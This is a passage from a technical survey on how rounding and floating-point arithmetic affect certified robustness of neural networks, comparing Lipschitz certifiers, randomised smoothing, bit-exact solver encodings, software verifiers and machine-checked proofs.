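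The check also certified no images on the networks that Murray had altered to make rounding errors large. This is the right outcome for a user who receives weights from an untrusted source, but it includes rejecting many images for which the search found no misclassified neighbour.

### Why CIFAR-10 loses so much

Murray attributes the CIFAR-10 loss to the task rather than to the size of the network. The EMNIST network, which has 62 classes, has hidden layers of the same sizes as the CIFAR-10 network but loses less than one percentage point. Murray also trained networks of different widths on HIGGS, a particle-physics dataset with 28 measurements per event. Increasing the width from 128 to 1,024 neurons per layer raised the loss from 0.42 to 5.93 percentage points. With measurement, the loss was at most 1.4 percentage points.

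Part of the explanation is that the CIFAR-10 network leaves little margin for rounding error. In Murray's tests, attacks found misclassified neighbours for 3,342 of the 10,000 test images, so at most 66.58% could be robust at this radius. The real-arithmetic check certifies only 46.12%, which suggests that L is much too large for many images. On MNIST, by contrast, Tobler and colleagues found that the certified share was only 1.72 percentage points below the limit set by attacks. When L · ε already uses up most of an image's margin, even a modest rounding allowance can make certification fail.

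The allowance is also larger on CIFAR-10. An earlier version of Murray's paper, with the same certified shares, reports that the margin an image needs increases by an average of 4% on MNIST, 9% on Fashion MNIST and 109% on CIFAR-10. It attributes the difference to CIFAR-10's larger input. With 3,072 inputs instead of 784, the first layer's rounding factor is about four times as large. The EMNIST comparison does not rule out this explanation, because EMNIST images also have only 784 pixels.

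Two other features of the data probably contribute. Colour photographs have more pixels than digits and fewer black ones, so the input vectors have about three times the norm, and rounding error grows with that norm. The radius is less than half as large, which makes L · ε smaller and the rounding allowance larger relative to it.

### How it compares with GPUPoly

Murray compared the method with GPUPoly, which is also designed to cover the device's rounding. For GPUPoly, Murray converted each Euclidean radius into the smaller per-pixel limit described earlier, so GPUPoly only has to prove a weaker property, which is easier.

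GPUPoly's released versions did not match the float32 execution that Murray wanted to certify. By default, ERAN runs GPUPoly in float64 and covers float64 execution. A second configuration covers float32 execution but also calculates in float32, and outward rounding makes its intervals so wide that it verifies almost nothing on four of the five networks. Murray therefore modified GPUPoly to calculate in float64 while allowing for float32 rounding in the network's multiplications.

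The table shows verified robust accuracy on the full test sets.

| Network | GPUPoly, real arithmetic | GPUPoly, float32 as released | GPUPoly, float32 as modified | Murray, float32 with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.09% | 90.46% | 96.73% | 95.31% |
| Fashion MNIST | 49.43% | 0.02% | 17.49% | 79.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | 41.26% | 0.02% | 3.00% | 27.52% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 74.46% | 0.00% | 52.13% | 75.01% |
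| EMNIST, 47 classes | 54.54% | 0.00% | 0.69% | 70.06% |

On CIFAR-10, GPUPoly verifies more images than the Lipschitz method in real arithmetic, but far fewer when rounding error is included. Murray attributes this to where each tool adds its allowance for rounding error. GPUPoly widens the bounds on every product it computes, and these small increases compound as it traces bounds back through the layers. The Lipschitz method adds a single total allowance to the margin, and that allowance grows only with the layers' spectral norms.

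The modified GPUPoly took 92 to 547 milliseconds per image on a data-centre GPU, while Murray's certifier took 2 to 16 milliseconds on a laptop. With measurements, Murray's certifier was still 11 to 26 times as fast as GPUPoly when its time included the norm computation, spread over the test set.

These results call for some caution. The modified GPUPoly does not fully allow for float32 rounding in additions, so it is a benchmark rather than a usable certifier. This favours GPUPoly, as does its smaller set of permitted changes. But every network in the comparison was trained to have small Lipschitz constants, which suits Murray's method, so the results don't show which tool would do better on networks trained for narrow intervals or in the ordinary way. Murray also wrote the modification to the competing tool, although the paper prints it in full so that others can check it.

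### What is proved, and for which networks

The two Lipschitz certifiers have complementary guarantees. Tobler and colleagues verified their certifier's code, but only for a network in real arithmetic. Murray's theory covers floating-point execution, and the proof assistant Rocq has checked it, including the overflow conditions, the rounding check, the use of float64 measurements and the float64 Gram iteration. The proofs assume nine standard properties of the spectral norm. Murray's certifier is a Python program and is not formally verified. Murray tested its real-arithmetic part against the verified certifier's output, but a programming error in the rounding part could still produce a false certificate, as the errors in Leino's software did.

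A certifier that combines both guarantees seems feasible. An early version of the Python program had only about 2,000 lines, and the check needs no solver or search. The float64 Gram iteration would be the hardest part to verify, because the proof would have to cover the matrix multiplication software.

The implementation handles fully connected networks with ReLU in the hidden layers and no activation at the output. The theory also allows other activations that add no rounding error, such as the absolute value. Convolutions are linear, so Murray expects the theory to cover them too, given upper bounds on their spectral norms. Delattre and colleagues designed their method to provide such bounds. The theory does not yet include the rounding introduced by smooth activations, batch normalisation as a separate step, or residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Murray expects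 batch normalisation and residual connections to need one more term each. Image networks such as ResNet-18 use convolutions and residual connections, so the current certifier cannot process them.

The device must also round each operation to the nearest value. For software that replaces subnormal numbers with zero, Murray derives larger constants that make the certificate valid with or without the replacement. These make a negligible difference in float32, but this extension has not been checked in Rocq. The theory does not cover tensor cores, fused operations or other specialised routines. A model of tensor cores that add float16 products in float32 would be especially useful, because the present method certifies nothing in float16.

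## Randomised smoothing in finite precision

The certifiers described so far follow a network's arithmetic layer by layer, so each new kind of layer needs new mathematics. Randomised smoothing only counts the network's predictions on noisy inputs, so it works with any architecture. Rounding inside the network does not affect the proof, but rounding in the random noise does.

### From votes to a radius

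*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) defines a smoothed classifier g from any classifier f. For an input x, g returns the class that f is most likely to return when independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ is added to every pixel value.

Suppose f returns class A for noisy copies of x with probability at least p, where p is above 1/2. Then g returns A for every input closer to x than

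R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

in Euclidean distance. Here Φ is the standard normal distribution function, so Φ⁻¹(0.841) is about 1.

The proof bounds how far shifting x by δ can lower the probability of A, using p as the only information about f. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result on hypothesis tests, the worst f consistent with p has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, and the shift moves the noisy copies straight towards it. The probability of A then falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ), which stays above 1/2 as long as ‖δ‖ is below R. Since such an f exists, p alone cannot justify a larger radius.

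For a neural network, p has no formula, so the certifier estimates it:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and take the most frequent class as A.
2. Classify n fresh noisy copies and count the votes for A.
3. Compute a lower bound on p that holds with probability at least 1 − α, using the Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard bound for such counts.
4. If the bound is above 1/2, return A and the radius. Otherwise abstain.

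Cohen and colleagues use n = 100,000 and α = 0.001. If σ is 0.5 and 99,000 of the copies are classified as A, the lower bound is 0.9890. Φ⁻¹(0.9890) is 2.29, so the certified radius is 0.5 × 2.29 = 1.145.

The sample count limits the radius even when the vote is unanimous, because n votes for A only show that p is at least α^(1/n). The table gives radii as multiples of σ for α = 0.001.

| Noisy copies n | 99% vote for A | All vote for A |
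|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.35 | 1.50 |
| 1,000 | 1.98 | 2.46 |
| 10,000 | 2.21 | 3.20 |
| 100,000 | 2.29 | 3.81 |

The failure probability α matters much less. Lowering it from 0.001 to 0.000001 reduces the last entry from 3.81 to 3.64. A larger σ raises every radius, but the noise also hides more of the image, so the classifier gets more images wrong.

### What the certificate covers

Each certificate may be false with probability up to α, even in exact arithmetic. With α = 0.001, a test set of 10,000 images could produce about ten false certificates on average.

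The certificate applies to g and not to the original network f, so it does not protect a device that runs f once per image. The device must also take a vote over noisy copies of the image, and a vote over few copies only approximates g. The prediction procedure of Cohen and colleagues abstains when the vote is too close, and it returns a class other than g's with probability at most α. With 100 copies, a prediction on ImageNet (a large collection of photographs) took 0.15 seconds, and the procedure abstained on 12% of images. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. An attacker who stays within the certified radius cannot change g's class but may be able to bring the vote close to a tie and force an abstention.

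The theorem allows f to be any deterministic or random function, so f can be the deployed execution itself, including its rounding. This removes the need for a deviation bound, even in float16 or on tensor cores. But the certifier and the device must run the same f, which in practice means the same chip, software and batch size. The outputs of f must also not depend on earlier inputs. In *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, Voráček and Hein (2023) give the example of a classifier that returns one class for its first million calls and another afterwards, which would produce false certificates.

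### How noise can reveal the input

The theorem holds because the noisy copies of two nearby inputs overlap, so if f returns A for most copies of one input, it must often return A for copies of the other. Floating-point addition can remove this overlap.

Suppose numbers have three significant decimal digits and the input is 0.824. To reach a result near 0.01, the noise must be near −0.81, where adjacent numbers are 0.001 apart, so the result can be 0.011 or 0.012 but not 0.0113. If the input is 0, the result equals the noise, which can be 0.0113. A classifier that receives 0.0113 can therefore rule out 0.824 as the input.

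Voráček and Hein use this rounding effect to build a one-line classifier. It subtracts a fixed number a from its input, adds a back, and returns class 1 if the result equals the original input. In the decimal example with a = 0.824, 0.011 passes this test, while 0.0113 becomes 0.011 and fails.

They set a = 210/255, a possible pixel value, and σ = 0.5. All 100,000 noisy copies of a passed the test, but only 46% of the noisy copies of 0 did. The smoothed classifier therefore gives class 1 at a and class 0 at 0, which is only 0.82 away. But the standard procedure certifies a radius of 1.9 around a, or 1.26 with a simpler and looser statistical bound. Both radii are false because they extend past 0, and taking more samples would only enlarge them.

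The problem is worse for images because each pixel value can help distinguish one image from another. For a typical CIFAR-10 image, Voráček and Hein find a second image that differs by at most 2/255 per pixel value. At each of at least 1,536 positions, a noisy value of the first image has at most a 99% chance of also being a possible noisy value of the second. The chance that a whole noisy copy of the first image could also have come from the second is then at most 0.99^1536, or about 2 in 10 million. A vote over 100,000 noisy copies of the first image may therefore contain no information about the second.

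They used this effect to construct a two-class CIFAR-10 classifier that received correct-class certificates of radius 3 on all of the first 1,000 test images. Each of these images has a misclassified neighbour within distance 1. The construction needs only linear layers and ReLU. A dishonest manufacturer could combine it with an ordinary network so that the false certificates appear only on a test set the manufacturer already knows.

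These classifiers were built to exploit the flaw. For ordinary trained networks, Voráček and Hein found no substantial difference between sound and standard certificates. They also could not reproduce the smoothing attack of Jin and colleagues, and they suspect that some of its successes came from repeated tries against a random vote.

### Sound noise for inputs on a grid

Rounding each noisy image to a coarse grid before classification would not make the proof valid, even though it would hide most of the telltale low-order bits. Ordinary software also generates the noise in floating point, so the samples only approximately follow a Gaussian distribution, and no one has bounded the difference for this purpose.

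The repair by Voráček and Hein uses the fact that image pixels are already integers from 0 to 255. It makes rounding to integers part of the classifier, and then samples the rounded noisy pixels directly:

1. For a black pixel (value 0), compute the probability that Gaussian noise rounds to each integer. This is the area under the bell curve within half a unit of that integer.
2. Store the cumulative probabilities as boundaries between 0 and 2^64, computed with exact symbolic mathematics. This happens once.
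3. Draw a random 64-bit integer and look up the interval it falls into. The interval gives the noise.
4. Add the noise to the pixel as an integer, and clip the result to a fixed range.

No step that handles the image rounds anything. The rounded values are distributed as if the device had added real Gaussian noise and then rounded, so the original theorem applies to the network preceded by the rounding step. A draw that lands exactly on a boundary is ambiguous and counts as a vote against A. The chance of any such draw in 100,000 noisy ImageNet images is below 0.000004.

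The procedure assumes fair random bits. Software normally provides pseudo-random ones, and Voráček and Hein suggest a cryptographically secure generator as a reasonable substitute.

The time per image depends on whether the certifier reuses its noise. The table gives this time on a Tesla V100 GPU, with 100,000 noisy copies of each image for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet.

| Network | Standard smoothing | Sound, same noise for all images | Sound, fresh noise for each image |
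|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 9.82 s | 9.87 s | 31.70 s |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 8.65 s | 8.67 s | 129 s |

Computing the boundaries adds four to six minutes in total. Reusing noise is valid for a fixed test set, where the only effect is that failures on different images are no longer independent. It is riskier in live use, because an attacker who learned the stored noise could look for an input on which those samples give a misleading result.

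In the main CIFAR-10 comparison, the certified accuracy of the sound and standard procedures differed by at most 0.4 percentage points at any radius, or two of the 500 images. On the one-line classifier, the sound procedure certified a radius of only 0.6, which correctly excludes the input 0.82 away.

If an input is not on a grid, the certifier can round it first and reduce the radius by the distance the input moved. For an input with 3,072 values and a grid step of 1/1000, the reduction is at most 0.028.

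### Smoothing with integers only

In *Integer-arithmetic-only Certified Robustness for Quantized Neural Networks*, Lin, Lou and colleagues (2021) move the whole procedure, including the network, to integers. They train the network for 8-bit arithmetic and add noise from the discrete Gaussian distribution, which gives each integer k a probability proportional to e^(−k²/2σ²). The certificate covers changes within a Euclidean radius that alter pixels by whole steps. A stored table replaces Φ⁻¹, and the program returns the squared radius to avoid computing a square root.

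On a desktop processor, certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 55.8 seconds with the 8-bit network and 194.4 seconds with float32 smoothing, a speed-up of 3.5 times. For Caltech-101, a set of larger photographs, the times were 29.5 and 159.9 seconds, a speed-up of 5.4 times. The gains probably come from the 8-bit network being faster to run, since the method does not reduce the number of noisy copies. On an iPhone 11, the float32 version took more than eight minutes for one CIFAR-10 image.

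Voráček and Hein raise two objections to the certificates. The first is that the inverse of the discrete cumulative distribution function is a step function, so with σ = 1 the only possible radii are 0, 1, 2 and so on, although a perturbation that changes two pixels by one step each has length √2. The second, more serious objection is that the proof treats the bound p as the exact probability of a half-space, but many values of p lead to the same half-space, and they cannot all equal its probability.

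A small example shows that the theorem fails as stated. Let f have one integer input and return class A for 3 and for every integer up to 0. With σ = 1, f assigns class A to noisy copies of 0 with probability 0.704. The theorem's formula then gives a radius R of 1, and the certificate includes changes of exactly that length. But f assigns class A to noisy copies of 1 with probability only 0.354, so g's output changes. Excluding changes of exactly length R would fix this case, but not similar examples with three inputs. The printed algorithm appears to use the ordinary Φ⁻¹, which gives a radius of 0.54 here and no false certificate, but the published proof does not cover that version.

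The grid procedure can avoid this problem because its sampler also needs only integers and a table once the boundaries are stored. In Voráček and Hein's experiments, the noisy pixels span 3,316 levels, too many for an 8-bit input. Clipping the pixels to a narrower range might reduce accuracy but would not make the certificates unsound.

### What a certificate costs

A standard certificate takes 100,100 runs of the network. Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds per ImageNet image on an NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti. Murray's Lipschitz certifier needs only milliseconds, though for much smaller networks.

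A fixed sample count is often wasteful. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, considers the common case where a user only wants to know whether an image is robust at a given radius. Ten noisy copies of the image may be enough to show that certification is hopeless. But a certifier that applied the ordinary bound after every copy and stopped at the first good result would exceed its allowed failure probability, because each check is another chance to be wrong.

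Voráček's solution is a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that all hold at once with probability 1 − α. One version checks after 2, 4, 8 and so on copies. The check after 2^k copies has an allowed failure probability of α/(k(k + 1)), and these probabilities add up to α. With σ = 0.5, a radius of 0.5 requires p to exceed 0.841. If every copy votes for A, a one-sided version of this scheme can stop after 64 copies.

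Better statistics can also get more from the same samples. For example, *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) bounds the probabilities of the competing classes as well as that of A. A simple correction would divide α among all 1,000 ImageNet classes, while this method typically corrects for the equivalent of three to five. It used 10,000 copies per image and needed no extra runs of the network. *RRISE* (2026) lists further approaches, such as using fewer samples for easy images and reusing results from a related classifier.

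Larger reductions in computation have required a weaker guarantee. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) replace the certificate with a test that needs only one noisy copy of the input. They calibrate the test's strictness on a set of unlabelled images so that, on average, at most 5% of all future inputs pass the test after an attack has changed their class. The guarantee assumes that the unaltered inputs resemble the calibration images, and it does not certify any individual image.

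In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) avoid most runs of the network by approximating it near x with a linear function. They estimate how noise would spread the network's scores, then draw the votes from a simple distribution fitted to that estimate. They also timed a version of Voráček's method on the same A100 GPU.

| Method | Dataset | Standard cost per image | Reduced cost | Guarantee |
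|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence sequence | CIFAR-10 | 9.8 s | 1.2 s | as before |
| Confidence sequence | ImageNet | 123.5 s | 24.9 s | as before |
| Cheap test alone | ImageNet | 2,000 runs | 51 runs | average over inputs |
| Cheap test, then full certificate if it rejects | ImageNet | 2,000 runs | 829 runs | average over inputs |
| Linear approximation | CIFAR-10 | 9.8 s | 0.7 s | only for the approximation |
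| Linear approximation | ImageNet | 123.5 s | 10.8 s | only for the approximation |

The quick test uses 51 runs, 50 of them for the vote that chooses the class. At a radius of 0.14, 56% of images passed this test alone, compared with 70% for the full certificate. Using the full certificate as a fallback raised the share to 72%, slightly more than the full certificate alone, because some images pass only the quick test.

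The linear approximation is also the fastest on small devices. On a Raspberry Pi 4, it cut the time for one CIFAR-10 image from 691 to 1.4 seconds. But its statistical bound covers only the draws from the fitted distribution, not the error of the approximation, which appears to be large. For CIFAR-10 networks trained without noise, real votes put the correct class above 1/2 with the required confidence on only 8.4% of images. With the approximation, the figure was 85.4% for the same kind of network and the same σ. Both figures should describe the same probabilities, so the approximation's radii are not certificates for the smoothed network.

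## Verifying the deployed code bit by bit

Bit-exact verification describes every operation of the implementation exactly, including rounding, and has a solver search for an input that violates the property. Randomised smoothing, by contrast, avoids the network's internal arithmetic by counting its predictions. If the solver finds a violation, anyone can confirm it by running the network on that input. If it proves that none exists, the property holds for the results the device computes, without a deviation bound. No other approach gives as strong a guarantee, but so far this one has worked only on small networks.

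### Encoding one multiply-add

Take a fixed-point device with 4 fractional bits that computes the score 0.5625 · x − 0.75. It stores the weight as 9 and the constant as 12, in units of 1/16, and rounds to nearest by adding 8 before the shift. If x is now the integer that stands for the input, the whole computation is

p = 9x

r = (p + 8) shifted right by 4 bits

s = r − 12

Suppose we want to prove that the score s is negative for x = 20 and x = 21, which stand for 1.25 and 1.3125. This holds in real arithmetic, where the larger input gives −0.012. The solver receives the three equations, the range of x and the negation of the property, s ≥ 0. It finds the counterexample x = 21, with p = 189, r = 12 and s = 0. A verifier that assumed real arithmetic would prove the property even though the device violates it.

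A bit-vector solver represents every bit of x, p, r and s as a true-or-false variable and every addition and multiplication as a logic circuit. It then searches for values that satisfy all the circuits. Shifts and overflow are easy to express this way, but each multiplication produces a large circuit, and a layer with 784 inputs and 64 neurons has 50,176 multiplications.

A mixed-integer linear programme (MILP) uses whole-number variables and linear inequalities instead. The shift in the example becomes

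16r ≤ p + 8 ≤ 16r + 15

with r a whole number. For p = 189, only r = 12 fits, because 197 lies between 192 and 207. If the device adds the full products and rounds the total once, the programme needs one such variable per neuron. If it rounds every product, the programme needs one per weight.

*An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks* (Mistry, Saha and Biswas, 2022) describes a verifier built on this idea with the commercial solver Gurobi. The verifier covers devices that round once per neuron, and neurons may have different numbers of fractional bits. In the paper's worked example, a neuron's four inputs have 5, 4, 3 and 2 fractional bits. The device cuts every input to 2 fractional bits, multiplies, adds the bias, shifts, and gets 4.25, whereas real arithmetic gives about 4.40.

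On several MNIST networks and three other benchmarks, the verifier solved significantly more problems than the bit-vector methods. On problems that both solved, it typically took about a tenth of the time.

If an exact encoding describes the device incorrectly, the proof applies to a different device. The worked example has two slips of this kind. It rounds a bias of −21.76 to −21, although the stated rule is to round down, and it gives the range of an 8-bit number as −256 to 255, which takes 9 bits. Neither slip changes the example's answer or shows that the verifier has the same faults.

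The solver is another weak point. Gurobi, like the solvers behind MIPVerify, computes in floating point, and it accepts a value as an integer if it is within a small tolerance of one. A user can check a counterexample by running the network in integer arithmetic, but there is no equally simple way to check a result that no counterexample exists.

The encoding also assumes that the device's memory holds the correct weights. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (2025) covers attacks that flip bits in the memory storing a deployed network's parameters.

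### More bits can remove robustness

A proof for one bit width does not carry over to another. In 2020, Mirco Giacobbe, Thomas Henzinger and Mathias Lechner showed that a quantised network can gain robustness, lose it and regain it as the number of bits increases.

A classifier with one weight is enough to show why. Let its margin be 4 − 0.3x, and let the input be 12, which an attacker may change by 1 in either direction. The smallest margin is at 13, where real arithmetic gives 0.1, so the classifier is robust. A fixed-point device has to round the weight 0.3:

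| Fractional bits | Stored weight | Margin at 12 | Margin at 13 | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 | yes |
| 4 | 0.3125 | 0.25 | −0.0625 | no |
| 6 | 0.296875 | 0.4375 | 0.1406 | yes |

Every other step is exact here, so the difference comes only from rounding the weight. The weight rounds up with 4 bits and down with 2 or 6.

As suggested earlier, a designer could use 17 fractional bits on a chip where tests show that 13 are enough. A robustness proof for the 13-bit network would not cover the 17-bit one, so the designer would have to verify the format the device uses.

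### How hard the problem is

For ReLU networks in real arithmetic, finding a counterexample is NP-complete. Once we know which ReLUs are on, only linear constraints remain, and a computer can check those quickly. The problem is hard because there are so many possible on-off combinations.

In 2021, Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić proved that bit-exact verification of quantised networks is PSPACE-hard. It is therefore at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve using memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input, however long it takes. Most computer scientists believe that some of these problems are harder than any in NP.

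The extra hardness in this result comes from a more general problem, where the word lengths are part of the input and written in binary, so a short specification can describe exponentially long words. An ordinary 8-bit network has a fixed word length, and anyone can check a proposed counterexample by running the network. The search for a counterexample is therefore in NP, as it is for a real-arithmetic network.

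Rounding makes the search harder in practice too. Each rounding step turns a linear function into a step function, so the problem is no longer linear even once we know which ReLUs are on.

### Running software verifiers on floating-point code

Floating-point operations are harder to encode than integer ones. The encoding of an addition has to compare two exponents, shift one number by a distance that depends on the input, add, and apply the ties-to-even rule. Infinities and invalid results need extra cases.

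General-purpose software verifiers already contain such descriptions, because engineers use these tools to find bugs in C programs. A C program also specifies details that common network formats leave open, such as the order of additions. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) tested how well these verifiers handle neural-network code.

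One example is the SoftSign activation, x/(|x| + 1), which never decreases in real arithmetic. In float32, an input of 15 gives 0.9375, but an input of about 15.000003 gives 0.93749994. Adding 1 to the larger input gives a denominator just above 16, where adjacent float32 numbers are twice as far apart as they are near 15. The sum rounds up, so the denominator grows proportionally more than the numerator.

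Their benchmark, NeuroCodeBench 2.0, contains 912 short C programs, each with a property to prove or refute. The property holds in 450 of them and fails in 462. The programs range from single functions to whole networks with up to 170,000 parameters. To know the right answers in advance, the researchers used three methods:

- For functions of one variable, they tried every float32 number.
- They designed some networks so that the answer follows from the construction.
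- For properties taken from a network verification competition, they replayed known counterexamples.

Some of the "safe" labels are less certain. For 125 competition properties, Manino and colleagues had to trust verifiers that assume real arithmetic. Another 54 labels rely on a Lipschitz bound that holds in real arithmetic, although most of these properties leave a wide safety margin. For 2 of the 208 violated competition properties, none of the known counterexamples worked in the C version, which is direct evidence that the arithmetic matters. The researchers dropped both properties.

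Eight verifiers ran with the settings their developers had chosen for the 2024 software verification competition. Each run was limited to 15 minutes of processor time and 15 GB of memory.

| Verifier | Correct | Wrongly reported a violation | Wrongly reported safe | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 121 | 0 | 420 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 0 | 750 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 82 | 0 | 715 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 0 | 10 | 853 |
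| CPAChecker | 37 | 0 | 0 | 875 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 12 | 0 | 864 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 0 | 898 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 0 | 903 |

On average, a verifier gave the right answer for 11% of the programs and a wrong one for 3%. A false alarm wastes time, but a user can expose it by running the program on the reported input if the tool provides one, as CBMC does but Pinaka does not. A wrong "safe" verdict is more serious because it is equivalent to a false certificate. PeSCo gave 34 "safe" verdicts, and 10 of them were wrong.

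All the researchers also work on ESBMC, the most successful of the tools that made no errors, though they say they left it unchanged for the comparison. Among its other versions, the 2023 one gave 295 wrong verdicts on the same benchmark, including 210 false proofs of safety, mainly because one of its proof algorithms was implemented incorrectly. The fault went unnoticed until the first version of the benchmark appeared. The 2025 version solved 231 programs but wrongly reported ten others as safe. The 2026 version made no errors but solved only 114.

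### Where the software verifiers stop

Success fell quickly once the programs contained whole networks. The next table gives the average over all eight verifiers.

| Category | Programs | Solved correctly | Wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single layers with 2 to 10 values | 86 | 42% | 4% |
| Activation functions | 57 | 25% | 16% |
| Mathematical functions | 58 | 16% | 14% |
| Networks with a bounded Lipschitz constant | 108 | 9.8% | 0% |
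| Networks that encode logic puzzles | 96 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| Networks that approximate a polynomial | 96 | 6.6% | 0% |
| Hopfield networks, which correct errors in their input | 80 | 5.9% | 3.8% |
| Controllers trained by reinforcement learning | 296 | 3% | 0% |
| Networks that predict how a physical system evolves | 35 | 0% | 0% |

Only CBMC reached any verdict on the reinforcement-learning controllers, solving 80 of 296 programs. ESBMC's proofs were limited to much smaller networks. Among the Lipschitz-bounded networks, it proved properties only for the narrowest, which have fewer than 80 parameters, though it found some counterexamples in wider ones. ESBMC also solved every five-variable logic puzzle, which use networks of up to 322 parameters.

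Summation order may be part of the difficulty. Manino and colleagues cite earlier work in which software verifiers could not prove that different matrix multiplication algorithms give equivalent results for inputs larger than 10 × 10 × 10.

The C99 standard leaves the accuracy of functions such as the exponential and tanh up to each implementation, so a proof about a C program that calls them has to be tied to a particular maths library. Many verifiers either stop at such a call or assume that it can return almost anything, and that assumption causes most of CBMC's false alarms.

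The researchers therefore added the source code of two maths libraries to the programs. With one of them, MUSL, CBMC's wrong verdicts fell from 121 to 25 and Pinaka's from 82 to 5. But CPAChecker's rose from 0 to 17 and PeSCo's from 10 to 45. ESBMC gave 3 wrong verdicts and solved fewer programs than before.

The results apply to a float32 C program that runs its operations in the written order, as on a microcontroller whose compiler preserves that order. A proof about this program would not cover a GPU library that uses its own summation order, because the library is a different program.

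### Intervals inside a solver

A solver can also cover floating-point execution without modelling every bit. *Sound Floating-Point Neural Network Verification with MILP* (2024), by Shifu Yang and colleagues, presents FMIPVerify, a verifier that Murray describes as a mixed-integer programme representing floating-point values by intervals of real numbers. In such a method, each interval must contain the rounded result. The solver can then prove robustness for the deployed execution, but an apparent counterexample may arise only because the intervals are too wide.

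This method has not scaled far beyond small networks either. Murray reports that Yang and colleagues tested it on MNIST and Fashion MNIST images reduced to 7 by 7 pixels. Their networks were about a tenth the size of Murray's, the smallest of which has 216,000 parameters.

### Proofs that another program can check

All these methods require trusting a large solver, and the history of ESBMC shows how long a serious bug can remain in one. The software verification competition discourages lucky guesses by having other verifiers check each result, but Manino and colleagues point out that those verifiers can be wrong too. A better safeguard is for the solver to produce a proof that a much simpler program can check.

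*A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2025) presents such a checker for the verifier Marabou. Imandra is both a programming language and a theorem prover, so the program that runs is the one the researchers proved correct. The checker uses exact arithmetic.

Their example network has two inputs between 0 and 1 and computes

f₁ = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂)

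f₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

y = 2f₂ − f₁

The question is whether y can lie between 4 and 5. Marabou splits the problem into two cases and refutes each one:

1. If the second ReLU is off, f₂ is 0. Since f₁ is at least 0 and y at least 4, the expression 2f₂ − f₁ − y is at most −4. But the network's definition makes it exactly 0, so this case is impossible.
2. If the second ReLU is on, f₂ is at most 1. The same expression is then at most −2, which is also impossible.

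In a larger network, reaching a contradiction may require adding up many equations, each multiplied by a suitable number. Farkas' lemma, a classical theorem on linear inequalities, guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever a linear system has no solution. Marabou finds these multipliers. The checker only has to add up the multiplied equations, confirm that the result contradicts the bounds, and check that the splits cover every case. Desmartin and colleagues proved in Imandra that if the checker accepts a proof, no counterexample exists.

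The overhead measurements cover two small networks, a collision predictor and a robot controller, and proofs smaller than 5 MB. Both Marabou's C++ checker and the Imandra checker accepted every proof.

| Network | ReLUs | Proofs checked | Solving | C++ checker | Imandra checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | 137 | 276 | 5.40 s | 0.003 s | 24.64 s |
| Robot navigation | 32 | 180 | 5.62 s | 0.03 s | 26.72 s |

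The times are averages per proof. Checking in Imandra took almost five times as long as finding the proof, and hundreds to thousands of times as long as checking in C++. This is partly because the Imandra checker uses exact arithmetic, and partly because it stores its data in simple lists, which are easy to reason about but slow. Desmartin and colleagues expect better data structures to speed it up considerably. They left out 17 proofs for the first network and 33 for the second because the files were too large, so the averages understate the time needed for harder problems.

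The checker removes the risk of accepting a wrong proof caused by rounding in Marabou. It does not account for rounding on the device, because the equations describe the network in real arithmetic.

### Floating-point theorems in proof assistants

A proof assistant can also verify a single general theorem about rounding that covers all networks of a certain kind. LAProof, which Ariel Kellison and colleagues published in 2023, is a library of standard rounding-error bounds for linear algebra, machine-checked in the proof assistant Rocq. Murray's Lipschitz theory builds on it. FloatLib and TorchLean, both from 2026, provide floating-point arithmetic for another proof assistant, Lean.

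Most of the effort in this approach goes into writing the proof. The theorem does not have to be proved again for each image, so certification remains a quick calculation. Rocq can also list every assumption a theorem depends on. Murray's results assume only the nine properties of the spectral norm mentioned earlier, the existence of such a norm, and six axioms from Rocq's standard library.

Murray developed the Rocq proofs with the help of generative AI, then reviewed the definitions, assumptions and main theorem statements. Rocq checks each proof step the same way whether a person or an AI wrote it, so the review could focus on whether the theorems were stated correctly.

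### Which computation each proof covers

Most specialised network verifiers analyse only the real-arithmetic network. Murray lists α,β-CROWN, Marabou, NeuralSAT and nnenum among those that assume real arithmetic both for the network and for their own calculations. Differential verification, which bounds the difference between a network and its quantised or pruned version, makes the same assumption about the network. Its bounds therefore cover the change in the weights but not the rounding that occurs when either version runs.

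| Approach | Computation covered | What the user still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Bit-vector solving | deployed fixed-point execution | the description of the device, and the solver |
| Mistry and colleagues' MILP encoding | deployed fixed-point execution | the same, including a solver that computes in floating point |
| Software verifiers | float32 C program | the compiler, the maths library and the verifier |
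| FMIPVerify | deployed floating-point execution | the rounding model and the solver |
| Marabou with the Imandra checker | real-arithmetic network | Imandra, and the translation of the network into equations |
| Theorems based on LAProof | any execution that follows the standard rounding model | Rocq, the device's rounding, and the program that applies the theorem |

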